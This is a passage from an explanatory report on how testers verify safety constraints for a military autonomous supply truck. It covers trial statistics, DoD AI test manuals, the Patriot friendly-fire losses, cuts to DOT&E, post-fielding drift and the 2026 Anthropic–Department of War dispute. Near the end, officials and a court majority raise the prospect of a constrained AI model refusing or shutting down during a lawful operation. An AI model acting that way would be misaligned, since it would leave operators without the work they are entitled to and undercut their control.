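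One partial solution is to put the rule in the specification and the number in the test plan. The specification could require the truck to be able to stop within the distance it has confirmed to be clear. This rule remains correct if the Army fits better cameras, moves the trucks to gravel or doubles the load. Testers would use the stopping formula to calculate the distance for each configuration and surface. But a general rule leaves more room to argue about whether the truck has met it, here over what counts as "confirmed". The number is also easier to relax quietly in a test plan, which the programme office writes. The using command's representative should therefore have to agree to any change in the number, even when the programme manager rates the risk as medium and the standard would not require that agreement.

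## What testers can and cannot verify

Testers have to find out if the supply vehicle keeps to its stopping distance, whether that distance appears in the specification or in the test plan. They can be nearly certain about the speed governor, because engineers can read its coded rule. They can only watch how the learned person-detector behaves in some situations and estimate how it will behave in others.

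### Good averages and broken limits

Testers measure performance by estimating how well a system works over a range of cases, but to verify a constraint they must establish that the system stays within a limit in every condition the limit covers.

The usual measures for a learned detector are averages. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the operational test manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test master plans to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For a detector that looks for people in camera images, accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right, precision is the share of the people it reports who are really there, and recall is the share of real people it reports. Accuracy can be very misleading. If one image in a hundred contains a person, a detector that never reports anyone is 99% accurate but has zero recall.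 Recall exposes this fault, but it is still an average over the people the testers happened to include.

Suppose the truck meets 10,000 people in a trial, of whom 9,800 are standing and 200 are crouching. The detector misses 10 of the standing people and 80 of the crouching ones. Its recall is 99.1%, above a target of 98%, yet the truck fails to brake for two in five crouching people. If the Army then moves the truck to a repair yard where one person in five is crouching, the detector will miss about 8% of the people it meets.

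Testers therefore need separate results for each condition that could matter, starting with those listed in the hazard analysis. A tester who receives only the 98% target has little reason to separate the results.

A system's performance also depends on its operators. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) note that a system with a 95% reliable algorithm may do worse in practice than one with a 90% reliable algorithm if its users struggle to make up for the errors. They add that many designs assume a person will step in when the machine goes wrong, but testers generally do not check this assumption well.

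### How many trials the supply vehicle needs

Testers cannot prove that the truck never breaks its 12-metre constraint, however many clean runs they record, though a single violation would disprove it. A testable version of the claim has to state a rate and a level of confidence. For example, the Army might require 95% confidence that the truck breaks the constraint on fewer than 1 in 10,000 occasions when a person comes into its path.

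To find the number of trials, imagine a truck that only just fails, with a true violation rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. It gets through one encounter cleanly with probability 0.9999, and through *n* encounters with probability 0.9999ⁿ. The testers want this truck to pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Testers need about 30,000 trials with no violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 stops with no failures.

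If the testers want to allow one violation, they must add the probability of seeing exactly one:

0.9999ⁿ + *n* × 0.0001 × 0.9999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This gives about 47,000 trials. The extra runs make the test fairer to a good truck. Consider one whose true rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the requirement:

| Violations allowed | Trials needed | Track time at six minutes a trial | Chance that the good truck passes |
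|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3,000 hours | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 4,700 hours | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6,300 hours | 97% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 30,000 trials, see one violation and then continue to 47,000, a truck that falls just short of the requirement will pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

Even the shortest test would take 375 eight-hour days with one truck on one track. Ten trucks on ten tracks could finish it in under eight weeks, if the Army had that many available.

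The required rate is also less strict than it sounds. If 50 trucks each meet 40 people a day, the fleet has 2,000 encounters a day, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows one violation every five days on average. Most of these would be near misses, but the using command should still see the five-day figure before it agrees to the requirement.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers set up 100 scenes, each with its own dummy, light and background, and drive through each one 300 times. The detector may respond almost identically on every run through the same scene, in which case the testers have closer to 100 independent trials than 30,000. A hundred trials without a violation show only that fewer than about 3 in 100 such scenes cause one.

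The trials must also resemble the depot. If 2% of the people in the trials are crouching, 30,000 trials include only 600 crouching people, and a clean result shows only that the violation rate for crouching people is below 1 in 200. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need another 30,000 trials, all with crouching dummies. The dummies must look enough like people to the detector that success with dummies predicts success with people.

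Finally, the truck must stay the same throughout the trials. If the contractor retrains the detector, the 30,000 trials are evidence only about the old one, though the evidence about the brakes and the governor remains valid because nobody changed them. Testers can run recordings of the earlier trials through the new detector in a few hours to check whether it has become worse at those scenes. This check doesn't cover scenes they never recorded, and the new detector may do well only because the contractor trained it on the recordings. If updates arrive every three months, the detector will change several times before a 375-day test is finished.

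A better design can reduce testing more than a better test plan. Suppose the truck also has a separate distance sensor with its own coded braking rule. If the detector and the sensor each fail in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Showing that each device meets its limit takes about 300 trials without a failure, so the total falls from 30,000 trials to 600. The combined confidence may drop to 90%, because either result could be wrong. The larger weakness is the assumption that the failures are unrelated, which 600 trials cannot establish. Thick dust, for example, might blind both devices at once. Engineers would have to look for such shared causes by analysis, but reviewers can at least check that analysis, and the Army is unlikely to wait a year for 30,000 trials.

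### What each group of testers owes

Developmental testers must tell the programme manager early where the truck falls short of its requirements. They would run most of the 600 or 30,000 trials, because they have the closed track and the instruments, and because the contractor can still change the design cheaply at that stage.

Operational testers must judge whether soldiers can do their job with the truck and report to the officials who decide on fielding. They cannot verify a rate of 1 in 10,000, because a two-week trial with one platoon might produce only a few hundred encounters. Helmer and colleagues note that most AI needs a large number of test cases, while a test team might get tens of human participants at best. But the trial could reveal that soldiers spend half their time crouching beside trailers, which would show that the requirement was based on wrong assumptions about the depot.

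Neither group can turn a discovery into a requirement. Under the Department of Defense manual, the test team must "inform program requirements, requests for proposals, and acquisition contracts". The operational test agency works with the programme manager to inform contract terms on access to training data, models and safety documents. A tester who finds the crouching problem can propose a new limit, but the using command and the programme office decide whether to adopt it. The manual also requires the team to document unexpected behaviour and to record problems so that they inform later test planning, but it contains no matching duty to fix what the team finds.

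Testers can report a danger but, for good reasons, cannot order a redesign. If they could, they would soon be judging their own ideas, and they would not have to find the money or explain the delay. The drawback is that the programme manager weighs fixing a reported danger against everything else he or she wants to pay for. Even the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) advises and reports but does not run the programmes. An unfavourable report can embarrass a programme's managers without stopping the programme.

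### What the operational test manual requires

Much of the manual concerns data, because a detector's score means little if the contractor trained it on the test images. The manual separates four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers teach the model with it. Nobody may use it to judge operational performance. | Developers, and testers through the programme manager |
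| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust the training settings. It comes from the same population as the training data. | Developers, and testers through the programme manager |
| Test | Developers and testers measure what the finished model can and cannot do. It may come from the same population again. | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model copes with realistic new data, including unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. It shares no item with the other three. | Testers and a trusted agent who helps them maintain it, but not developers |

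For the supply vehicle, the independent set might contain images that the Army's test agency collects in the depots where the vehicle will work. If the contractor's training images contain no crouching people, its validation and test sets probably contain none either, and the detector could score well on all three even if it misses crouching people. The independent set is the testers' main chance to find this gap before soldiers use the vehicle.

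The protection has limits. The programme manager, who has a delivery date to meet, sets up the trusted agent together with the test organisations and so has some influence over the arrangement. The hidden images also become less secret with use, because each time the testers describe a failure in enough detail for the contractor to fix it, the contractor learns something about them. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which helps if the new images cover new situations. The manual is imprecise where it has test agencies withhold "the test datasets", since elsewhere it has developers share them. The withheld data is presumably the independent set, and a programme's own plan should specify this.

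Operational testers must also collect data to judge the system against the five ethical principles and to judge its safety, which the manual describes as minimising accidents, mistakes and misuse that could cause unnecessary harm. The master plan must show alignment with the principles and include a strategy for evaluating safety. The manual defines each principle in a sentence or so and refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for specifics. It leaves the CDAO to set policy on how to define testable requirements for the principles, so testers still need someone else to supply the threshold for a principle such as "governable".

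Despite its broader title, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the truck's detector does. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to make a sequence of choices towards a goal, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI had matured. It had not done so by July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the version of 9 December 2024 with no recorded change.

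The department's general rules on operational testing still cover the excluded systems, but the detailed AI procedures do not. If the Army gave the supply vehicle a route planner trained by reinforcement learning, the manual would require an independent dataset for the detector and nothing equivalent for the planner. The manual also excludes AI agents that run on language models, although the department already uses agents. Leaving these systems out was reasonable in 2024, because nobody had worked out methods the manual could prescribe, but it has become harder to defend as their use has grown.

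### Requirements that someone can test

The department's two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing address an earlier problem, which is that testers often receive requirements they cannot use. Testers have traditionally checked whether a requirement is testable in principle. For AI, the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook also asks them to check whether they could build a workable test programme around it.

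The supply vehicle's rate of 1 in 10,000 passes the first check and may fail the second. With one track for six weeks, the testers could run 2,400 trials. Even if the vehicle never broke its limit, those trials would show only that it does so in fewer than 1 in 800 encounters. If the testers say so before the Army signs the contract, the programme office can pay for more tracks, add the distance sensor or lower the speed; otherwise, it will have a requirement that nobody will ever verify. The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. These suit the governor much better than the detector. Like the manual, the guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI for later.

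The second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), covers machines that act physically, whether people wrote their rules or a model learned them. It describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Its remedies include STPA, which it places under test planning, and runtime assurance, in which a simpler, more trustworthy monitor tracks the system and takes over when the system nears a limit. The truck's distance sensor would be a basic example. Testers could then spend much of their effort on the monitor, which they have a better chance of verifying.

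The autonomous systems guidebook also argues that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. But it leaves out organisational roles and responsibilities because it is "not a directive". A tester could reasonably conclude from it that they now carry more of the responsibility, though it gives them no new authority to match.

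### The Patriot losses of 2003

Testing and training can reveal a danger years before anyone fixes it. Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, can identify and engage targets largely by itself, using rules that people wrote. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

The obvious behavioural constraint on a Patriot missile battery was that it must not fire at a friendly aircraft. Meeting it depended partly on "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which aircraft carry so that their own side can recognise them. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. The full report is classified. According to SpaceNews, the public summary concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy, that their crews should have had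 a greater role in choosing targets, and that the system could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* quotes the summary as saying that IFF's poor performance had "been seen in many training exercises", and that the task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the campaign, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. That low rate is a poor measure of the constraint, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The number of flights does show how many chances a rare failure has to occur in a war. The exercises exposed the weakness with far fewer flights, so a lack of testing was not the main problem. IFF needs working equipment on both the aircraft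 and the ground, so a complete repair could involve several programmes and, for the Tornado, two countries. The task force's puzzlement suggests that no single office had both the duty and the money to make that repair.

A later DOT&E assessment of Patriot describes the same difficulty from the testers' side. The system was scheduled to enter an operational test before the Army had made a known fix, which had no funding. Management accepted the risk to the test result. Training was still inadequate for complex engagements, also for lack of money, and management accepted that too. The Army had satisfactorily addressed 14 of 23 earlier recommendations. The assessment does not record anyone formally accepting the separate risk that a pilot could be killed. The testers had done their duty by reporting the faults, but they did not control the budget.

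### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He argued that these hindered the rapid fielding of the best systems. He limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within a week, and estimated that this would save more than $300 million a year. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days.

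GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results of the order. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It had 30 afterwards. The posts that GAO lists for January 2026 add up to 45, so the office appears to have regained some. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff cuts do not explain every removal, since the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some programmes and the office decided others no longer needed its attention.

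GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access for about two months to test data that a contractor managed. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. This warning comes from people whose office had just lost most of its posts, and GAO did not trace any faulty weapon in the field to the cuts. Their account is still credible because they are describing their own workload.

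Critics in Congress want the department to reverse the decision. In a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the department had offered no analysis to justify the cuts. They also objected to the loss of senior civilians, who had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. That loss may matter as much as the reduced headcount, because the office can only report its findings and needs people whose reports are hard to ignore. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the money wasted on faulty weapons will eventually far exceed any saving. An earlier letter from Senator Warren's office cited press reports alleging that the cuts were retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a missile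 defence programme.

Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not meeting this requirement. As of June 2026, DOT&E was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The department called this a proactive measure for operational security. POGO replied that the removal appeared to break federal law, and found that the files were still on the site on 17 August. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that lawmakers had demanded an explanation. The reports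 were all unclassified, and a programme manager could once have used them to learn how another service's uncrewed vehicle had failed.

The supply vehicle might never have been on the oversight list. The Army's own test agency would test it either way, but the list affects who checks the test plan. Under the manual, the Director's office reviews and approves plans, and any departures from the procedures, for systems on the list. If the vehicle is off the list and the programme manager leaves crouching dummies out of the plan, one fewer person outside the Army could object.

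Fast-track programmes are the most exposed to weak oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips some of the usual steps. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO reported its officers' concern that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests, but did not report this as an established practice.

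### Proposals for faster testing

The pressure for speed is real, and some of the delay in testing is avoidable. Two months before the cuts, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Safe and Effective* (2025), which proposes ways to test AI more efficiently without weakening the tests. It recommends that the offices in charge of Responsible AI policy work with engineers and programme offices to write guidance that testers can measure against, translating a principle such as "equitable" into performance figures for each kind of system. Testers would then not have to invent their own definition for every programme, although the programme office would still have to put the figures into the contract.

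CNAS also wants the department to supply common, validated simulation tools, so that programmes stop building their own. A simulator could put the supply vehicle through 30,000 encounters overnight, but the result would be reliable only if the detector responded to simulated mechanics as it does to real ones. Testers could compare a few hundred simulated runs with matching runs on the track. This would expose a bad simulator, but it would be too few runs to show that the simulator matches the track for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. Simulation is therefore better for finding dangerous scenes to try on the track than for proving that the failure rate is low. It helps even less with testing operators. Helmer and colleagues report that there is not yet a validated way to simulate people working with AI.

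Another proposal is to adapt the safety rules for tests. Many of those rules protect crews, so testers could run an uncrewed truck at night or on ice with fewer precautions. In tests of the 12-metre constraint, the people at risk are outside the truck, so testers could drop many precautions on a closed track with dummies but few in an operational trial with soldiers on foot.

CNAS's cheapest proposal is for programme offices to talk to testers and operators early and keep revising the measures with them. CNAS would also have contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers know about learned components before a trial begins. In December 2025 GAO similarly recommended that the department's policies give testers a say in acquisition strategies from the start. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and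 rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote that it had carried out none of the 13 by 12 August 2026. For the supply vehicle, if the test agency has someone free to attend, a tester might need only one early meeting to point out that six weeks of track time is too little to verify a rate of 1 in 10,000.

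## Keeping constraints in force after fielding

A test result describes the supply truck that the testers drove, with the load, brakes and software it had that week. The Army may then keep the truck for 20 years. In that time soldiers will load it differently, mechanics will fit new parts and the contractor will retrain the person-detector, usually for good reasons. After enough of these changes the truck may no longer stop within 12 metres, although the specification still gives that figure.

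### How the stopping distance grows

The 12-metre figure assumes that the truck takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 4 metres per second squared. Suppose that, two years after fielding, the using command starts sending out trucks with extra water on board. The brakes are in good order, but they slow the heavier truck at only 3 metres per second squared. From 8 metres per second it now needs

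8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 3) = 14.7 metres.

Later that year the contractor delivers a new detector that finds more crouching people. The new model is larger and takes 0.6 seconds to report a person instead of 0.3. The brakes still need 0.2 seconds, so the total delay rises from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. With the new detector, a normally loaded truck needs 14.4 metres to stop and a heavy truck needs 17.1 metres.

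| Truck | Delay | Braking | Stopping distance from 8 m/s | Speed on reaching a person 12 m ahead | Highest speed that still allows a stop in 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As accepted | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 12.0 m | 0 | 8.0 m/s |
| Heavier load | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 14.7 m | 4.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s |
| Slower detector | 0.8 s | 4 m/s² | 14.4 m | 4.4 m/s | 7.1 m/s |
| Both | 0.8 s | 3 m/s² | 17.1 m | 5.5 m/s | 6.4 m/s |

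If a mechanic stepped out 12 metres ahead, the truck in the last case would hit them at about 20 km/h, even though nothing on it has broken. The new detector takes longer than its 0.3-second share of the delay, and a tester would catch that if the sustainment contract repeated the figure. But a contract meant to improve the detection of crouching people might specify only how many of them the detector must find.

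A safety margin might not help either. Suppose the engineers had added 3 metres and required 15 metres of clear ground. The staff who approve the heavier load could calculate 14.7 metres and go ahead because that is under 15. The contractor's software team could do the same with 14.4. Both calculations would be correct, but each team would have used most of the same 3 metres without knowing about the other.

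Other changes leave the figure correct but make the truck break the constraint more often. Moving the truck to the repair yard described earlier, where more people crouch, would raise the original detector's miss rate to about 8%, even with no change to the software. Engineers call this decline drift, because conditions have moved away from the training data. A new sensor can have a similar effect. If mechanics fit a replacement camera whose lens covers twice the width, a person 12 metres away looks as small as someone 24 metres away did before, and the detector may not find them in time.

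A new use can also introduce a harm that nobody analysed. If a unit under attack puts wounded soldiers in the back of the truck, hard braking that protects people on the road could injure someone on a stretcher. The original analysis treated a needless stop mainly as a threat to deliveries and equipment, because the truck carried only cargo.

The original risk acceptance doesn't cover any of these trucks, but it has no expiry date, so nobody receives a warning that it has lapsed.

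### Who would notice

The people who know about each change first usually have a reason to think it is harmless:

| Change | Who knows first | What they would probably check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier load | The unit's supply staff | Whether the axles and suspension can carry it | Weaker braking |
| Retrained, slower detector | The contractor's software team | How many people it finds | The delay it shares with the brakes |
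| New camera | Depot mechanics | Whether it fits and gives a clear picture | The smaller image of each person |
| Busier depot | The using command | Whether there is room for the trucks | How people there stand, crouch and dress |
| Carrying the wounded | The soldiers who load them | Whether the truck is faster than waiting | The effect of hard braking on a patient |

The programme manager should combine the load with the detector's delay. Configuration control would miss the extra load, the wounded soldiers and the busier depot.

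The truck's own records could supply some of the missing information. If it logs its speed, the time of each detection and the start of braking, an analyst can calculate the delay and the braking rate for every stop. The braking rate might vary by half a metre per second squared between stops because of slopes and road surfaces, but the average of 25 stops would clearly show a fall from 4 to 3. A fleet of 50 trucks could provide that many stops in a day. But someone has to collect and review the records, and in GAO's 2025 survey three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment.

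Missed people are harder to count, because the truck has no record of a person its detector did not see. The earlier fleet, with 2,000 encounters a day and a permitted violation rate of 1 in 10,000, should have about six violations in a 30-day month. If the rate doubles, it should have 12, but the monthly count varies by chance. An office that investigated whenever it counted 11 or more would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months at the permitted rate and catch the increase in about 65% of months at double that rate. These percentages hold only if somebody reports every violation. If soldiers report one in ten, collecting the same number of reports takes ten months.

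The separate distance sensor proposed earlier as a safeguard would also shorten the wait. It could save a picture each time it found something solid that the detector had not reported as a person, and a reviewer could then check the pictures for people. The work would be tedious because most pictures would show shrubs and trailers, but it would not depend on a frightened mechanic filling in a form.

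### Monitoring, retraining, re-testing and withdrawal

The Army's aviation and missile safety office has proposed that the commands receiving AI systems monitor them. Mutuel explained that the Army certifies equipment as safe for its intended use and surroundings before it goes to soldiers. The Army has traditionally treated the risk in the equipment separately from the risk in how units operate it. The office wanted to move towards a single "composite" risk, with the receiving command reporting back so that others could correct the risk assessment.

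The supply vehicle's longer stopping distance shows why the proposal makes sense. The problem involves both the equipment (the brakes) and the operation (the extra water), so assessing only one would miss it. The receiving command also sees the trucks every day and knows where they go. However, its soldiers have not seen the training images, may have nobody who can analyse the logs, and want their deliveries to arrive. They need a simple list of what to watch, such as the load, the surface and the number of people on foot. They also need the programme manager, as the constraint's owner, to act when they report a change.

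The contractor usually does the retraining, but the programme office has to request and fund it. A unit cannot order retraining, however many near misses it reports. If several customers complain, the contractor may be the first to notice that retraining is needed, but may have little reason to say so once the contract for improvements has ended.

Re-testing should depend on what has changed. To account for the extra water, testers could repeat the braking trials with a full load and keep their detector results. They could measure the slower detector's delay on a bench in an afternoon, but a retrained model also needs new trials with dummies. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation's office recommends repeating operational testing before substantive updates, which would cover the new detector. The recommendation probably would not cover a heavier load, because extra water is not an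 update.

For weapons, the department's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. If developers change a weapon after its initial operational test, testers must check again that its safety features still work. They run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests on the new software to find anything that has become worse. If the change, including one that comes from machine learning, gives the weapon a new operating state (a new mode of behaviour), they test that too. The directive was still current in July 2025, when DoD (2025) told readers to use its AI cybersecurity guide alongside it.

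The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would cover the supply vehicle only if the Army mounted a machine gun on it. Even then, it requires re-testing only when the system changes, so the Army could send the armed vehicle to a more crowded depot, or load it with more ammunition, without having to re-test it under the directive.

Cybersecurity staff do some of their reviews on a schedule, and these can reveal changes that nobody reported. In the July 2025 guide, DoD acknowledged that AI systems may keep changing during operations, through new training data, added models or a different technical approach. The guide is not retroactive, but DoD recommends that organisations use it when they update a system, where feasible, and during their annual review of security controls. DoD also recommends re-examining what information a system produces at least whenever the system needs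 a new authorisation to operate. A named authorising official then decides whether to change the system's security category. Staff must record any unresolved cybersecurity risk and track it until someone closes it.

That official comes closer to owning a limit than many people on the safety side do, because they have a defined decision to make at regular intervals. But the reviews are about keeping information confidential, accurate and available, so the supply vehicle could pass them all while needing 17.1 metres to stop. The guide explicitly leaves performance expectations to other documents, including the Responsible AI Toolkit. A yearly safety review modelled on these reviews could recalculate the stopping distance from the current load, delay and braking rate.

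Withdrawing the trucks is the quickest remedy, but it disrupts the unit most. A depot commander who learns that the trucks now take 17.1 metres to stop can park them or keep people out of their lanes. Lowering the speed cap to 6.4 metres per second would bring the stopping distance back to 12 metres and let water deliveries continue at four-fifths of the old speed, but only the programme office can change the governor. If the office tested a lower cap before fielding, it could let the commander select it on the spot.

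### When the model belongs to a supplier

A programme office finds it harder to have a contractor change a model, and to inspect the result, when the contractor sells that model to many customers and regards its workings as a trade secret. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that the government may obtain rights to technical data and software it helped to pay for. The extent of those rights can depend on who funded the development. Where the government did not help to pay, it typically relies on a licence. Executive orders of March and April 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable, so more programmes will probably depend on licences.

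A team sustaining the person-detector would need the following from the supplier:

| What the team needs | What the contract should provide | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Permission to inspect the training images and labels, and to give them to another company for retraining | Nobody can compare a new depot with the images, and only the original supplier can fix a gap |
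| Access to the model | An exact, numbered copy that government testers can run and time on their own images | The team has to trust the supplier's scores and may never measure the delay |
| Notice of updates | A description of each change, time to re-test, and the right to keep or restore the old version | The truck's behaviour may change before anyone has tested it |
| Notice of faults | Prompt warning of failures that other customers find | The Army may discover a known fault through an accident |

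The notice period for a supplier's update has to be long enough for testers to finish their trials. A month would be ample for 300 trials but too short for 2,400 on one track.

Notice of a model change matters even more when the government buys AI as a service, because the supplier provides the outputs continuously and may control when the model changes. The detector would have to run on the truck because it cannot wait for a radio link, but a route planner might run on the supplier's computers. A new version of the planner could save a few minutes by sending trucks between the parked trailers, where people step out only 6 metres ahead. The Army's detector and brakes would be unchanged, but the trucks would meet this dangerous situation far more often.

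GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four by the Department of Defense, and examined 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. It chose the purchases for variety, so the findings do not describe AI purchases in general. In some cases, companies had introduced AI to an agency that had no specific requirements for it. A sustainment team at such an agency would have no agreed standard to hold the model to when its performance declined.

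Declining performance was one of the concerns that led to the review, along with flawed training data and the difficulty of obtaining data rights. GAO recommended that the four agencies require staff to collect lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed. Programme offices could eventually take tested wording for data rights and update notices from these lessons. The lessons would not help the Army with a contract it had already signed, and those about one supplier's licence may not apply to another's.

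Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude for national security users, is one example of such an arrangement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic delivered the model but could not alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts once it was in use. The model did not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies tested before approving it for operational use.

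This arrangement protects the government from unannounced changes. It also prevents the supplier from seeing what people ask the model to do, so the supplier cannot notice when the model starts to fail. The department's staff therefore have to watch for drift. If they want the supplier's help, they must send it examples, which may be impossible for classified work.

### A supplier's own limits

Suppliers also set limits through their usage policies, so a limit on military use has two possible owners, the company that wrote it and the government that commands the operation. This led to a legal dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War in 2026.

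American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which redefined Responsible AI, then required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

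On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Formal designations under two procurement laws followed in early March.

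The department's argument starts with control of the armed forces, which are already limited by law and commanded by officials whom voters can replace. A company answers to neither the voters nor the chain of command, so Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had described an exceptions process in which officials would call the company in real time. A commander under fire could not rely on that process, because the company might refuse.

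Officials also doubted that the software would keep working. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Even a supplier with no remote access chooses how to train the next version, which the department will need. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the department accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over its lawful military uses.

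Anthropic's argument was partly about engineering. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to the department that the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave". The company had trained and tested Claude and did not believe the model could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, when a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough.

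The company also denied wanting a veto. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Before the designation, it had told the department that it did not object to the use its executive had asked about. The restrictions were only contractual, since the company could not enforce them technically. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department knew the terms when it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. On this view, a customer who dislikes a contract term can buy elsewhere, and the designation punished Anthropic for defending its position in public.

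The courts have reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation before her exceeded the underlying law, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Lin said the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

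The other designation rested on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington may review designations under that law. The court refused to suspend this one in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The majority held that this applied even though Anthropic has no remote switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also gave weight to the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

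Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deceit, and argued that the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

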